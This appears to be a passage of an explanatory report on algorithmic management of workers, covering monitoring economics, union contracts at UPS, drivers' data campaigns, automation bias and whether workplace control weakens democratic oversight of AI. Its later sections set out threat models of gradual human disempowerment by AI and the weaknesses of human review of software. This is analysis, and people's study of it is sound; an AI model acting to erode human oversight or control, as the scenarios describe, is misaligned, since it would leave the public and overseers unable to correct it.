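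Shapiro and Stiglitz discuss how a firm could profit from false accusations if workers posted performance bonds, money they would forfeit if caught slacking. Outsiders could rarely tell who was right. Employers have some reason to protect their reputations, but job applicants often can't tell fair dismissals from unfair ones. Bonuses that depend on camera alerts or ratings create a similar temptation, since the company saves money whenever an alert or a low rating costs a worker a bonus.

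The model also treats the cost of effort as fixed, although people may find the same work harder to bear when software watches them. If resentment raised e from $4 to $5, the necessary wage with q at 8 would be $16 instead of $14.80. *Money or Monitoring*, a field experiment with new hires at a Chinese car manufacturer, found that closer monitoring improved managers' ratings of performance but led more people to quit. Signing bonuses reduced quitting and lengthened working hours, but did not significantly improve performance. An employer that saves on wages through monitoring may therefore have to spend some of the savings replacing people who quit.

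Finally, the model assumes that employers set wages alone. A union could insist on $20.40 after the software arrives, and its members would then keep the whole premium. But employers can also use monitoring to prevent workers from forming a union. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) cites surveys of American union organisers, who reported that employers used such tools against the union in 14 percent of private-sector union elections in 1999–2003 and 32 percent in 2016–2021. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026) argues that researchers who want to support unions should study these barriers as well as design tools for organisers.

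### Technology that favours one group of workers

Economists have often attributed the growth of wage inequality since the late 1970s to computers that raised the demand for skilled workers. *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change* (Skott and Guy, 2007) offers another explanation. Before the 1980s, a trucking company usually had only a vague idea of where its drivers were. Satellite tracking did not change the skills drivers needed, but it let the company find and remove slack in their schedules. Managers experienced no such change, so they gained power relative to the drivers.

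To isolate this effect, Skott and Guy modelled two groups of workers who differ only in how well employers can monitor them. Unlike in the previous model, workers choose how much effort to put in. The table shows what happens when monitoring of one group becomes ten times as effective. Effort and wages are in the model's own units.

| How easily one group can replace the other | Monitored group's effort | Monitored group's wage | Monitored group's unemployment | Other group's wage |
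|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily | 0.45 → 0.72 | 4.45 → 5.73 | 21% → 18% | 4.45 → 5.90 |
| With difficulty | 0.45 → 0.69 | 4.45 → 4.63 | 21% → 19% | 4.45 → 6.73 |
| Hardly at all | 0.45 → 0.61 | 4.45 → 2.55 | 21% → 25% | 4.45 → 8.11 |

In Skott and Guy's model, monitored workers always work harder, but their pay can rise or fall. If a haulage company needs a fixed number of planners for every hundred deliveries, it gains little from extra effort by its drivers, so it needs fewer of them and can pay them less. If drivers could take over some of the planning, their effort would be more valuable and their wages could rise. Skott and Guy consider the cases less favourable to workers more realistic, based on estimates for workers with different skills. The model requires estimates for workers with different amounts of power, but they knew of none. They do not claim that monitoring explains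 the whole rise in inequality. In *Earnings Inequality, Power Bias, and Mismatch* (2023), a later version of the argument, Skott adds that weaker unions and falling minimum wages reinforced the effect.

There is little direct evidence on wages. The best comes from the Kenyan minibus trial, where drivers whose owners had the tracking app worked longer hours for about the same pay, as the model predicts. The drop in British Uber drivers' hourly earnings is weaker evidence, because new drivers may have caused much of it.

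AI in general may affect pay differently from monitoring. *Artificial intelligence technologies and employee pay in the United Kingdom* draws on surveys of employers and of 6,000 workers. IFOW's summary of the research, *Can AI help close the UK pay gap?*, suggests that AI could make pay fairer if workers have a say. However, only a third of British employers involve employees in discussions about pay, and only a quarter in decisions about investing in technology.

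### Drivers rebuild their pay records

Data that gives an employer power can also help workers if they can get hold of it. Four British Uber drivers began requesting their data from the company in July 2018. By March 2019, they said Uber had sent late, incomplete and mostly unintelligible files and then stopped replying. They threatened to sue under the GDPR (TaxiPoint, 2019).

The drivers wanted their GPS records and the total time they had spent on the platform. Responsible Data's *Data Protection Stories* explains that this data would let them calculate their hourly pay and support claims for holiday pay and a legal minimum wage. Suppose a driver earns £600 in a week and spends 24 hours on trips. By Uber's method, the driver earns £25 an hour. If the log shows that the driver was available for 40 hours, the rate falls to £15 an hour, or £10 after subtracting £200 for fuel and other costs.

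A driver can use their own records to see what they earned, but needs many drivers' records to find out how the pay system works. One of the four drivers, James Farrar, founded Worker Info Exchange to help others obtain their data. In 2020 he and the drivers' union ADCU planned a "data trust", a collection of records outside the platforms' control that would help drivers bargain collectively. According to Fortune (2020), the plan depended on platforms releasing the data in a format that other software can read, and Farrar accused Uber of deliberately preventing this.

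The campaign's clearest success was the 2025 Oxford study of Uber's pay, which no driver could have done with the app alone. The drivers succeeded because they had a legal right to the data, an organisation to collect it and computer scientists to analyse it. Workers with less help can struggle. In Geneva, a driver named Guillaume requested his data during a dispute over back pay, but the files were hard to understand even with help from two specialist groups, according to Brave New Europe's *Gig Economy Project*.

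The study also came about seven years after the first requests, and its findings did not require Uber to change its pay system. Drivers are now trying to force a change in court. The Dutch collective claim against Uber's automated pay also alleges that the company unlawfully used drivers' past data to train its algorithm, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026). Uber categorically rejects the allegations. TaxiPoint reports that research commissioned for the claim found that real hourly pay had fallen by €7.15, but this figure comes from one side of the lawsuit.

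To avoid such delays, Adams-Prassl proposes requiring employers to give worker representatives a continuous supply of machine-readable data on individual workers who consent. A union could then notice a fall in pay within weeks, but it would also have to protect a valuable collection of personal data.

### Cameras and sensors at UPS

Union contracts can limit how employers monitor workers. In a 2023 contract with the Teamsters union that runs until July 2028, the parcel company UPS agreed not to use driver-facing cameras. According to the union's summary (Teamsters, 2023), UPS must prove that any such cameras are disabled and may not discipline anyone based solely on technology. Road-facing cameras remain, but UPS cannot use them for discipline.

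The Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) also gives the union time to respond to significant new technology. UPS must provide details at least 45 days before a meeting with the union, and except in an emergency it cannot introduce the change until that meeting is over. Disagreements go to a formal dispute procedure. The union cannot veto the change and may not unreasonably delay the meeting, but its members can object before the company has paid for and installed the equipment everywhere.

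A broad exception can defeat a rule in such agreements. An earlier UPS contract restricted dismissals based solely on GPS data but made an exception for "dishonesty". TDU, a reform group within the union, complained in *Technology & Discipline* that the company used this exception in the vast majority of its technology-based dismissals. UPS accused drivers of dishonesty for things such as recording an attempted delivery when they had missed a package. TDU was campaigning against the contract's weaknesses, so its estimate may be high.

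Enforcement is also difficult. The current contract allows sensors that warn distracted drivers, and TDU told members in 2023 that these would record no data and send none to management. TDU later received reports that managers in some areas were questioning drivers about the alerts, according to its *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*. If the reports are right, managers are somehow getting information about the alerts. The contract bans them from using it this way except during a driver's training or 30-day qualifying period, but drivers need to know the rule to file a grievance.

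The Teamsters' size and willingness to strike probably helped. The union represents 340,000 UPS workers and reached the deal about a week before a strike could have disrupted deliveries across the country, according to Hadero's *UPS reaches deal with 340,000-person union, averting potentially disastrous strike* (2023). But a huge workforce is not essential, since the same union won a ban on driver-facing cameras at DHL in an agreement that covers only 3,500 members. Most of Amazon's van drivers, however, work for contractors, so a strike against one contractor would not stop deliveries elsewhere or directly bind Amazon, which chose the cameras.

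A survey of 1,634 American union members in early 2025 also suggests that putting pressure on employers helps unions win contract clauses on monitoring. Equitable Growth reports that members whose union had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to have such a clause, as were members whose union had invited them to bargaining sessions. Both links remained after the researcher accounted for members' sector, union and personal characteristics. There may still be another explanation, such as active unions doing more to tell members what is in their contract.

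In the survey, 38 percent of members reported having at least one such clause, while 42 percent did not know whether they had any. The most common clause, which 23 percent reported, requires only notice of new monitoring tools. About a quarter of the members said they understood how the technology affected their job but had no meaningful influence over it.

### Works councils can approve monitoring too

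Works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, have stronger rights in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, where an employer needs the council's approval to introduce technology that monitors employees. In *Contested Transparency*, Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 21,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use data analytics to monitor performance, although one might expect approval rights to reduce monitoring.

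Larger workplaces are more likely to have both representatives and expensive software, which could explain the link between representation and monitoring. The researchers therefore also compared workplaces just above and just below the number of employees at which laws grant representation rights. These workplaces should otherwise be similar, so a jump in monitoring at the threshold probably comes from representation. They found that representation increased monitoring in this comparison too.

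Belloc and colleagues suggest that monitoring is more worthwhile for employers when worker representatives can limit how managers use the data, because workers then resent it less. Employers might also want better evidence before punishing staff who have more protection against arbitrary discipline. The data are not enough to test these explanations, because the survey recorded whether a workplace used monitoring but not what the rules were. A workplace whose council let managers see only team averages would be counted the same as one whose council let them see individual scores.

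The results still show that representation and monitoring are compatible, which weakens the objection that giving workers a say would prevent employers from using new technology. Among workplaces with representatives and many jobs that involve solving unfamiliar problems, those with digital monitoring were also more likely to have introduced new production processes. But giving workers a say over software may do little to raise their pay. Earlier research cited by Belloc and colleagues found that employee representation in company decisions had little or no effect on wages, partly because unions in much of Europe negotiate pay for a whole industry.

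### Rules instead of a supervisor's discretion

Workers may also want protection from their immediate supervisor. The OECD says software could make managers' decisions more consistent and objective. Suppose a supervisor has four overtime shifts a week for 12 people and keeps giving them to the same friends. Software that rotated the shifts would give everyone one shift every three weeks, and anyone could check this by counting.

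The UPS contract contains a similar safeguard that doesn't need AI. When the company needs extra people for work inside its buildings and has no established local practice, it must use a posted list of volunteers in order of seniority. If a supervisor does the work instead, the worker who should have had it can claim double pay for the time. This protects workers because they can see their place on the list and have a way to enforce the rule. Seniority is unfair to newcomers, who come last, but a supervisor cannot adjust it to favour a friend.

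Software protects workers from a biased supervisor much less if it assigns overtime according to that supervisor's past appraisals. No studies seem to directly compare a biased supervisor with software judging the same workers, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The best available evidence is indirect, such as the finding that records of work quality helped freelancers from poorer countries overcome clients' prejudice.

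People may also trust software too readily. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 people do repeated tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination of the two. The AI, trained on evaluation principles set by humans, gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 percent. Workers stayed as motivated as before and did not feel less fairly treated, apparently because a machine's judgment upset them less than a person's. People might react more strongly to a cut in the wage they live on. If they do not, employers will face less resistance to low ratings from software than from a supervisor, whether or not the ratings are accurate.

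## Does control at work make capable AI harder to oversee democratically?

The wider worry about algorithmic management is that a society which accepts such control at work will struggle to govern AI that can make far more decisions than today's scoring software. The worry combines five claims, or links:

1. Sensors, data and contracts already in place let employers hand decisions to a stronger model without a new negotiation.
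2. People grow used to being scored and stop objecting.
3. Firms lose the supervisors who could tell when the software is wrong.
4. People with less say at work take less part in politics.
5. Workers who matter less to production lose leverage over firms and governments.

If one link fails, the others can still hold. For example, employers could become locked into their software even if workers never got used to it. Suppose each of the five links had a 20 percent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold would be about 0.03 percent, but the chance that at least one holds would be 67 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real links overlap. Still, the claim that control at work makes oversight somewhat harder requires only one link to hold, while the claim that it makes oversight nearly impossible requires most of them.

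### Sensors and contracts already in place

Amazon would need no new equipment to have a model decide which American pickers get a warning. Its scanners already record each worker's pace, and managers already act on the software's prompts. The remaining change would be to let the software issue the warning itself, which a vendor or an internal team could do in an update.

Economists and political scientists call this kind of situation path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices easier than others. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model in which buyers choose in turn between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer prefers one of them, but a technology also becomes more valuable with every earlier user, for instance because more people know how to operate it. Suppose the buyers who prefer A rate it four points above B, and each earlier user adds 0.1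 points to a technology's value. Once B is more than 40 users ahead, every buyer chooses B, so its lead can only grow. The first buyers' preferences may therefore determine which technology wins.

Something similar can happen inside one company. Suppose an employer scores individuals but would now gain €20,000 a year by looking only at team averages. Switching would cost €150,000 for new software, a new bonus scheme and retraining for managers. The change would take seven and a half years to pay for itself, so most managers would keep scoring individuals. The practice is then entrenched, meaning that the employer keeps it but would not choose it if starting again.

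The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that path dependence is often stronger in politics than in markets. People in authority can use it to change the rules in their favour, and politicians facing an election soon have little reason to pursue benefits that arrive much later. An employer that profits from knowing more than its workers can likewise spend some of the profit on lobbying against disclosure.

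David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. A regulator who inspected a warehouse scanner in 2012 could hardly have foreseen that a language model might be used to question workers about the gaps in their scans.

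The cases in this report fit Arthur's theory only partly. Burger King reused headsets that its staff already wore, an example of function creep. But employers have also reversed course quickly. Deliveroo dropped its priority booking eleven months after the Italian unions sued, and Meta suspended its recording of employees' computers about two months after announcing it. A rule in software is often cheaper to change than a conveyor belt. In the 1990s, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to the theory more broadly, arguing that markets rarely stay locked into a clearly worse technology because somebody can make money by offering a way out. That objection works less well for monitoring, since the employer chooses the software and the workers bear much of the harm.

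Some employers must negotiate before they upgrade. UPS must discuss significant new technology with the Teamsters, and German employers need their works council's approval for technology that monitors staff. These rules may still not be applied when an employer installs a better model behind the same dashboard, particularly if it describes the change as routine maintenance. A contract could close this gap by requiring talks whenever software takes over a decision from a person, even if the equipment stays the same.

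The evidence for this link is therefore indirect, consisting of a general theory and a few cases of reuse. The link would look wrong if firms that monitor workers heavily gave AI control over pay or dismissal no sooner than similar firms that monitor them little, or if upgrades regularly led to new negotiations.

### Getting used to being scored

Habituation would matter politically if people who are scored every day came to see this as normal and stopped supporting limits on it. Acceptance of workplace cameras seems to have grown in the United States. *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016), an article from the technology policy think tank ITIF, compares two surveys about employers using cameras to catch thieves. In 2005, 15 percent of respondents agreed with the practice and 43 percent disagreed. In the later survey, by the Pew Research Center, 54 percent found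 it acceptable and 24 percent did not.

ITIF acknowledges that the surveys used different methods. In the first, 42 percent took neither side, compared with 22 percent in the second, so the questions or answer options probably differed. Theft is also an unusually good reason for a camera, so someone who accepts a camera above the till may still object to software that times toilet visits.

Surveys that repeat the same questions are more reliable. *Ctrl-Shift* (Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles, 2022) used surveys of 6,676 people in the United States from 2019, 2020 and 2021. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, people became less willing to accept government uses of their data and more willing to accept uses related to health. This suggests that people judge the purpose of each use, since acceptance of both should have risen if exposure to data collection simply wore down resistance. However, two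 years is a short time, and the surveys did not follow the same individuals.

American lawyers have worried about habituation for decades, because the constitutional limits on police searches depend partly on how much privacy people reasonably expect. If people expect only the privacy they currently have, a government could shrink their rights by gradually watching them more. *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, a law review article, tested whether expectations follow the law. It surveyed Americans just before and just after *Riley v California*, a unanimous Supreme Court ruling that protected the contents of an arrested person's phone from police searches, and again one and two years later. Immediately after the ruling, people expected slightly more privacy in their phones, but only the 40 percent who had heard of it changed their view. A year later the effect had disappeared.

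This null result is useful, but it tests something rather different from life under a scoring system. The ruling gave people more privacy, whereas habituation means getting used to less. Most people also only read about the ruling, while a picker deals with her rate every few seconds. The article tested only quick changes in expectations, which it distinguishes from changes over decades.

A longer experiment put surveillance equipment in volunteers' homes in Helsinki. According to *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), participants felt particularly violated when the system captured nudity, physical appearance and sex. The researchers concluded that surveillance can disturb all six functions that psychologists attribute to privacy at home. The participants had answered an internet advertisement, so people who strongly dislike being watched probably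 stayed away, and a random sample might have reacted worse.

Workers can also get used to a system without approving of it. One worker quoted in *It's Always a Losing Game* wrote on Reddit that monitoring harmed "both worker and employer". Somebody who thinks this may still stop complaining at work, because it takes effort and can be risky. Voting for a law that restricts monitoring takes much less effort and carries no risk of dismissal. There could therefore be strong public support for regulation even if workers have stopped complaining.

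None of these studies followed employees from before their employer began to score them, so the evidence on workers is indirect at best. It gives little support to rapid habituation but does not rule out slow change over a generation. To test whether monitoring weakens support for limits on AI, researchers could survey people before they start a heavily monitored job and every year afterwards, and compare them with similar people in other jobs. If the monitored group's support held steady or rose, that would be evidence that it does not.

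### Losing people who can judge the software

The third link in the argument is that firms gradually replace supervisors who know the work firsthand with supervisors who know it only from a dashboard, or with nobody, and then cannot tell when a more capable system is making mistakes. For example, a supervisor who has spent years on a warehouse floor knows that one aisle is always slow because the lift breaks down. Without that experience, a supervisor looking at a dashboard may conclude that the picker is slow.

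People already have difficulty correcting software. They tend to rely on it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Those given a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. Participants with no aid did better on the monitoring task.

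Accurate software makes this problem harder to notice. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 account closures, and the software is right about 196 of them. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 98 percent of the time but will catch none of the four mistakes. As the software improves, reviewers get less practice at finding mistakes.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 40 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty software look safe, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Part of the problem is that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, Green told the Financial Times, according to Hindi (2025),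 in *Green*. The symbolic reviews of Uber drivers' accounts are a private-sector example of ineffective human oversight.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the task and that the people overseeing it can catch errors, and then seek democratic approval. Yet governments still rely heavily on individual reviewers. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI, from the White House's national framework to new state laws. If human review fails as a safeguard in the workplace, it will probably also fail in a benefits office.

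There is much less evidence that firms are losing supervisors with the necessary experience, though it is plausible because people learn to judge work by doing it or managing it. If 15 percent of a company's supervisors leave each year, about 44 of every 100 who managed without the software will remain after five years, and about 20 after ten. Their replacements could learn the job on the floor, but only if the company pays for it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how people might lose influence to AI, predicts that firms will invest less in human skills once they expect to automate the work.

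Experiments and policy reviews directly support the claim that people oversee software badly. The further claim that algorithmic management makes them worse at it rests on reasoning, but the false-alarm test suggested earlier for Uber's reviewers could test it too. If supervisors who have always used the software rejected as many false alarms as those who learned the job without it, that would cast doubt on the claim. Firms might also manage well with fewer supervisors if they employed skilled auditors who checked samples of decisions thoroughly.

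Losing supervisory jobs could also reduce political involvement. *Empowered for democracy*, a study that uses surveys from mainland Europe and British data that follow the same people over time, finds that employees without supervisory responsibilities tend to be less politically involved, which it attributes to a weaker sense of personal influence. This difference is larger in countries where employees otherwise have little say at work. If software replaced many junior managers in those countries, fewer people would have the experience of supervising others.

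### Voice at work and participation in politics

In 1970 the political theorist Carole Pateman argued that people learn to be citizens partly at work. In her view, helping to make decisions there gives people the confidence to question authority elsewhere, while only taking orders teaches them to defer. The best test of this idea is *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority* (Wu and Paluck, 2020), which reports randomised experiments in two very different workplaces.

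The larger experiment took place at a multinational company's textile factory in China, with 1,752 sewing workers in 65 groups. Nearly all were women, and their average age was about 32. Each group normally began the day with a 20-minute meeting in which the supervisor reviewed the group's output and set individual targets while the workers listened. In a randomly chosen half of the groups, the supervisor kept quiet at one meeting a week for six weeks. A research assistant instead encouraged the workers to discuss problems and ideas, and each worker announced her own production goal. These meetings took two hours in total.

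In the United States, the researchers ran a similar experiment with 172 administrative staff in 32 departments of a private university. Supervisors there led the new meetings themselves after training to listen without interrupting. The surveys took place four weeks after the last meeting in China and two weeks after the last one in the United States.

| Average score | Usual meetings | Participatory meetings |
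|---|---|---|
| China: deference to authority (1 to 6) | 4.23 | 3.87 |
| China: belief that the world is just (1 to 6) | 4.10 | 3.86 |
| China: interest and participation in politics (1 to 6) | 3.80 | 4.06 |
| China: participation in family and social life (1 to 6) | 4.41 | 4.54 |
| United States: deference to authority (1 to 7) | 2.90 | 2.70 |
| United States: belief that the world is just (1 to 7) | 4.18 | 3.93 |

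People who had spoken up at work became less deferential in general, and the Chinese workers also reported following politics more. They saw more conflict between managers and workers in Chinese society, but thought more highly of their own factory's management.

The differences are about a quarter to a third of a point on most of these measures, which is a lot for two hours of meetings. The American result is less certain. After adjustment for the workers' characteristics, the estimated drop in deference was 0.44 points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.85. That experiment also did not measure political participation. In China, workers reported their own participation on questionnaires handed out by the team that had run the meetings, so some may have given answers they thought the team would like.

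Neither experiment involved monitoring software. Both gave people more say, so they do not show that taking it away would make people more deferential. Someone who has had a say for years might get angry about losing it and join a union. In the Chinese experiment, research assistants sat in on the ordinary meetings and visibly took notes, so the comparison group was being watched as well as lectured. This could account for part of the difference. But nobody observed the ordinary meetings at the American university, and the results there were in the same direction.

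Budd, Lamare and Timming (2018) looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Learning about Democracy at Work*, using European Social Survey answers from more than 14,000 workers in 27 countries in 2010 and 2011. Workers who had more autonomy and more say in decisions at work were also more politically active.

According to a University of Illinois press release, Lamare said that civic participation is "heavily influenced" by experience at work. The paper describes its results only as "consistent with" such an influence. Each person answered only once, and people who like to speak up may both seek out jobs with more autonomy and go to more political meetings. The survey adds breadth to the factory experiment but is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

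There is direct evidence that having a say at work can change political attitudes, but only indirect evidence that algorithmic management reduces political participation. Some heavily monitored workplaces have active works councils, so algorithmic management does not always take away workers' say. It can also give workers a reason to organise, as it did for Uber's drivers and Deliveroo's riders. To test whether it reduces participation, researchers could follow workers at companies that introduce it site by site and record whether they vote, attend meetings or contact politicians. The claim would fail if workers at the first sites stayed at least as politically active as those at sites still waiting for it.

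### When firms and states need people less

The fifth link concerns AI that does the work instead of managing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) state it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power or any company planning it.

The argument starts from two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is explicit action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit, because economies and governments cannot function without people's labour and cooperation and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI replaced most of this labour, people would lose the income that makes businesses serve them and the ability to disrupt production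 by refusing to work.

Unions would lose leverage if machines took over much of their members' work. Suppose a strike at a warehouse stops $1 million of deliveries a day. If machines take over 80 percent of the orders, the same strike will stop only $200,000 worth. The workers will still have the legal right to strike, and their union may have as many members, but the company will be able to hold out much longer.

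Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. States have depended on citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the bureaucracy, which gave governments reasons to extend education and political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and officers can refuse. AI could provide much of the revenue, administration and security that states now get from citizens. Elections might continue while officials increasingly relied on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out laws.

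Obvious remedies, such as taxing AI companies to give every citizen an income, could backfire. This policy would protect people from poverty but also make them dependent on a government that no longer depends much on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one institution to another. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and they expect firms and countries that insist on keeping people in charge to lose ground to competitors.

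Kulveit and colleagues support the argument about governments partly with the example of rentier states, which live on oil or other natural resources rather than taxes on their citizens' work and are often less accountable to them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, makes the same comparison. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But it overstates the comparison when it says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway shows that oil wealth need not destroy accountability, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions have to come first. A token tax would also make a government more dependent on revenue from AI, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

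One objection to the argument is that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, as *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about responsibility for AI agents, argues. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies work hard to win their votes. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that pensioners live in societies that still need most other adults to work, and that formal rights can survive after they stop having much effect.

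*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals or take the decisions back. Permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. On this definition, a city that lets software schedule its buses has not lost power as long as it can replace the software or retrain someone, even if nobody remembers how to write a timetable by hand. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of permanent disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been rapid so far, but a long interruption would give institutions time to adapt.

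The link does not depend on monitoring at work, because AI could make workers less necessary even if employers had never monitored them. Monitoring may speed this up if employers use records of people's work to train their replacements, as some Meta employees feared. Otherwise, monitoring and replacement are largely separate, and laws that limit workplace scoring would do little to preserve workers' bargaining power as machines become able to do their jobs.

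The evidence is indirect because it comes from history and from states with unusual sources of income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These figures would show whether the predicted change was happening but not whether it harmed democracy. The argument would be much weaker if labour's share of income fell sharply in several democracies but their governments remained just as responsive to ordinary voters.

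### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more hopeful in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over several decades while people and institutions adapted. They argue that societies can govern AI with the kinds of tools they have used for other powerful technologies, though "normal" here does not mean harmless or predictable.

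A new AI capability affects the world only after someone turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws change around it. Each stage takes time and gives somebody a chance to intervene. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later explanation by Narayanan and Kapoor, stresses that this argument does not require AI progress to slow down. Risks arise when people deploy AI, so a laboratory breakthrough does not by itself remove society's control. At work, a stronger model would still have to pass through purchasing departments, safety inspectors, contracts and courts before an employer could use it to dismiss anyone.

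Narayanan and Kapoor also think that control does not depend on a person approving every decision. They agree that requiring approval usually turns the person into a "rubber stamp" or makes the product too slow to compete. They prefer audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically. For instance, if account closures suddenly doubled, a delivery platform could block them all until someone found out why. This is a good answer to the third link, because a few skilled auditors might catch errors that hundreds of rushed reviewers miss. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control, which is relevant to the fifth link because people in those jobs would still have leverage.

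Regulation can keep competition from forcing everyone to give up control. American garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies once competed partly by neglecting safety, which they could do because workers and customers bore the cost of accidents. Regulation ended this competition by making the companies bear more of that cost.

But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this does not always happen. When a car crashes, investigators can usually find out whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Algorithmic management seems closer to social media. Amazon and its critics still dispute whether the pace of work injures people, and drivers cannot easily prove that Uber's pricing lowered their pay. Clear harms, such as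 an account closed by mistake, are easier to regulate than gradual ones.

The essay is also more compatible with concern about work than its title suggests. Its list of serious systemic risks includes worsening labour conditions, concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than the catastrophes that other researchers fear. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, notes that their case against drastic regulation does not extend to laws on present harms such as labour displacement. Someone who accepts their view can therefore consistently support strict rules on workplace software.

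The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first aligning it (making it pursue the goals they intend). The disagreement about speed of adoption is probably the most important one for work. Most EU countries did not put the Platform Work Directive into national law within two years. Such delays would be a nuisance if employers took two decades to adopt AI managers, but if adoption took two years, employers would have made their decisions before the rules arrived.

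In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that societies should invest mainly in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than rely on emergency restrictions on AI companies. They think such restrictions would be brittle and would give governments too much power. But resilience needs many agencies and legislatures to cooperate, and they concede that the American government has become bad at this after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to block decisions. They think societies will have many chances to control AI, but accept that governments may fail to use them.

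### Early abuses as practice for later rules

Workplace software might even make capable AI easier to oversee, because it causes harm while the systems are still fairly simple, and that harm could prompt laws that later apply to more capable ones. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers, many of them trapped by a locked door. The state then investigated factories and passed dozens of laws on fire safety and working conditions, which later protected people in other industries too.

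Algorithmic management has already produced some useful institutions. Data protection inspectors have learned to examine scoring software inside a warehouse, and judges in Amsterdam have had to decide what counts as genuine human review. Drivers' groups have learned to collect and analyse records that no individual could interpret. Regulators learned from the French ruling on Amazon that courts may accept close measurement but insist on a reason for storing the results. An official who knows how to ask for the logs behind a rider's score will be better prepared to oversee a more capable system that decides who gets a loan or a hospital bed.

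This partly answers the first link, because rules can become entrenched just as software can. Once a company has hired reviewers, built an appeals process and trained managers to explain decisions, removing these protections may cost more than keeping them. Unions and agencies whose work depends on the rules will also defend them.

But scandals do not reliably lead to good rules. People have to notice the harm, agree about its cause and have enough political influence to demand a response. The harm and its cause are much clearer in a factory fire than in a gradual drop in hourly pay. Workers also had more influence in the early twentieth century than they would in an economy that no longer needed them, so the history of factory laws may be a poor guide to the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Rules written for simple software can also fail on more capable systems. For example,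 a law that requires a human to make the final decision gives little protection if the AI wrote the case file that the human reads.

Existing laws and rulings provide direct evidence about the workplace, but the claim that they will help with more capable AI is an extrapolation. If countries with years of experience regulating workplace software were no quicker or better at investigating advanced AI than countries without it, that would count against this hopeful view.

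### If AI replaces the monitored jobs first

The most closely monitored jobs may not last long enough to change anyone's political habits. Repetitive tasks that leave a clear record are the easiest for software to score, and the same features make them easier to automate. A call centre that has recorded and graded every call for years has a large set of examples for training software to replace its agents.

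The change could be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which firms combine people and AI. In one case, firms gradually reduce the human share of their workforce as AI improves. In the other, each firm uses either only people or only machines, and a small improvement in AI can drive all the human firms out of business at once. Suppose a human call centre charges €5.00 per call and an AI service charges €5.10. If better technology lets the AI service cut its price by about 4 percent, to €4.90, customers who care only about price will all switch. Workers in such an industry could keep their bargaining power until shortly before they lost their jobs.

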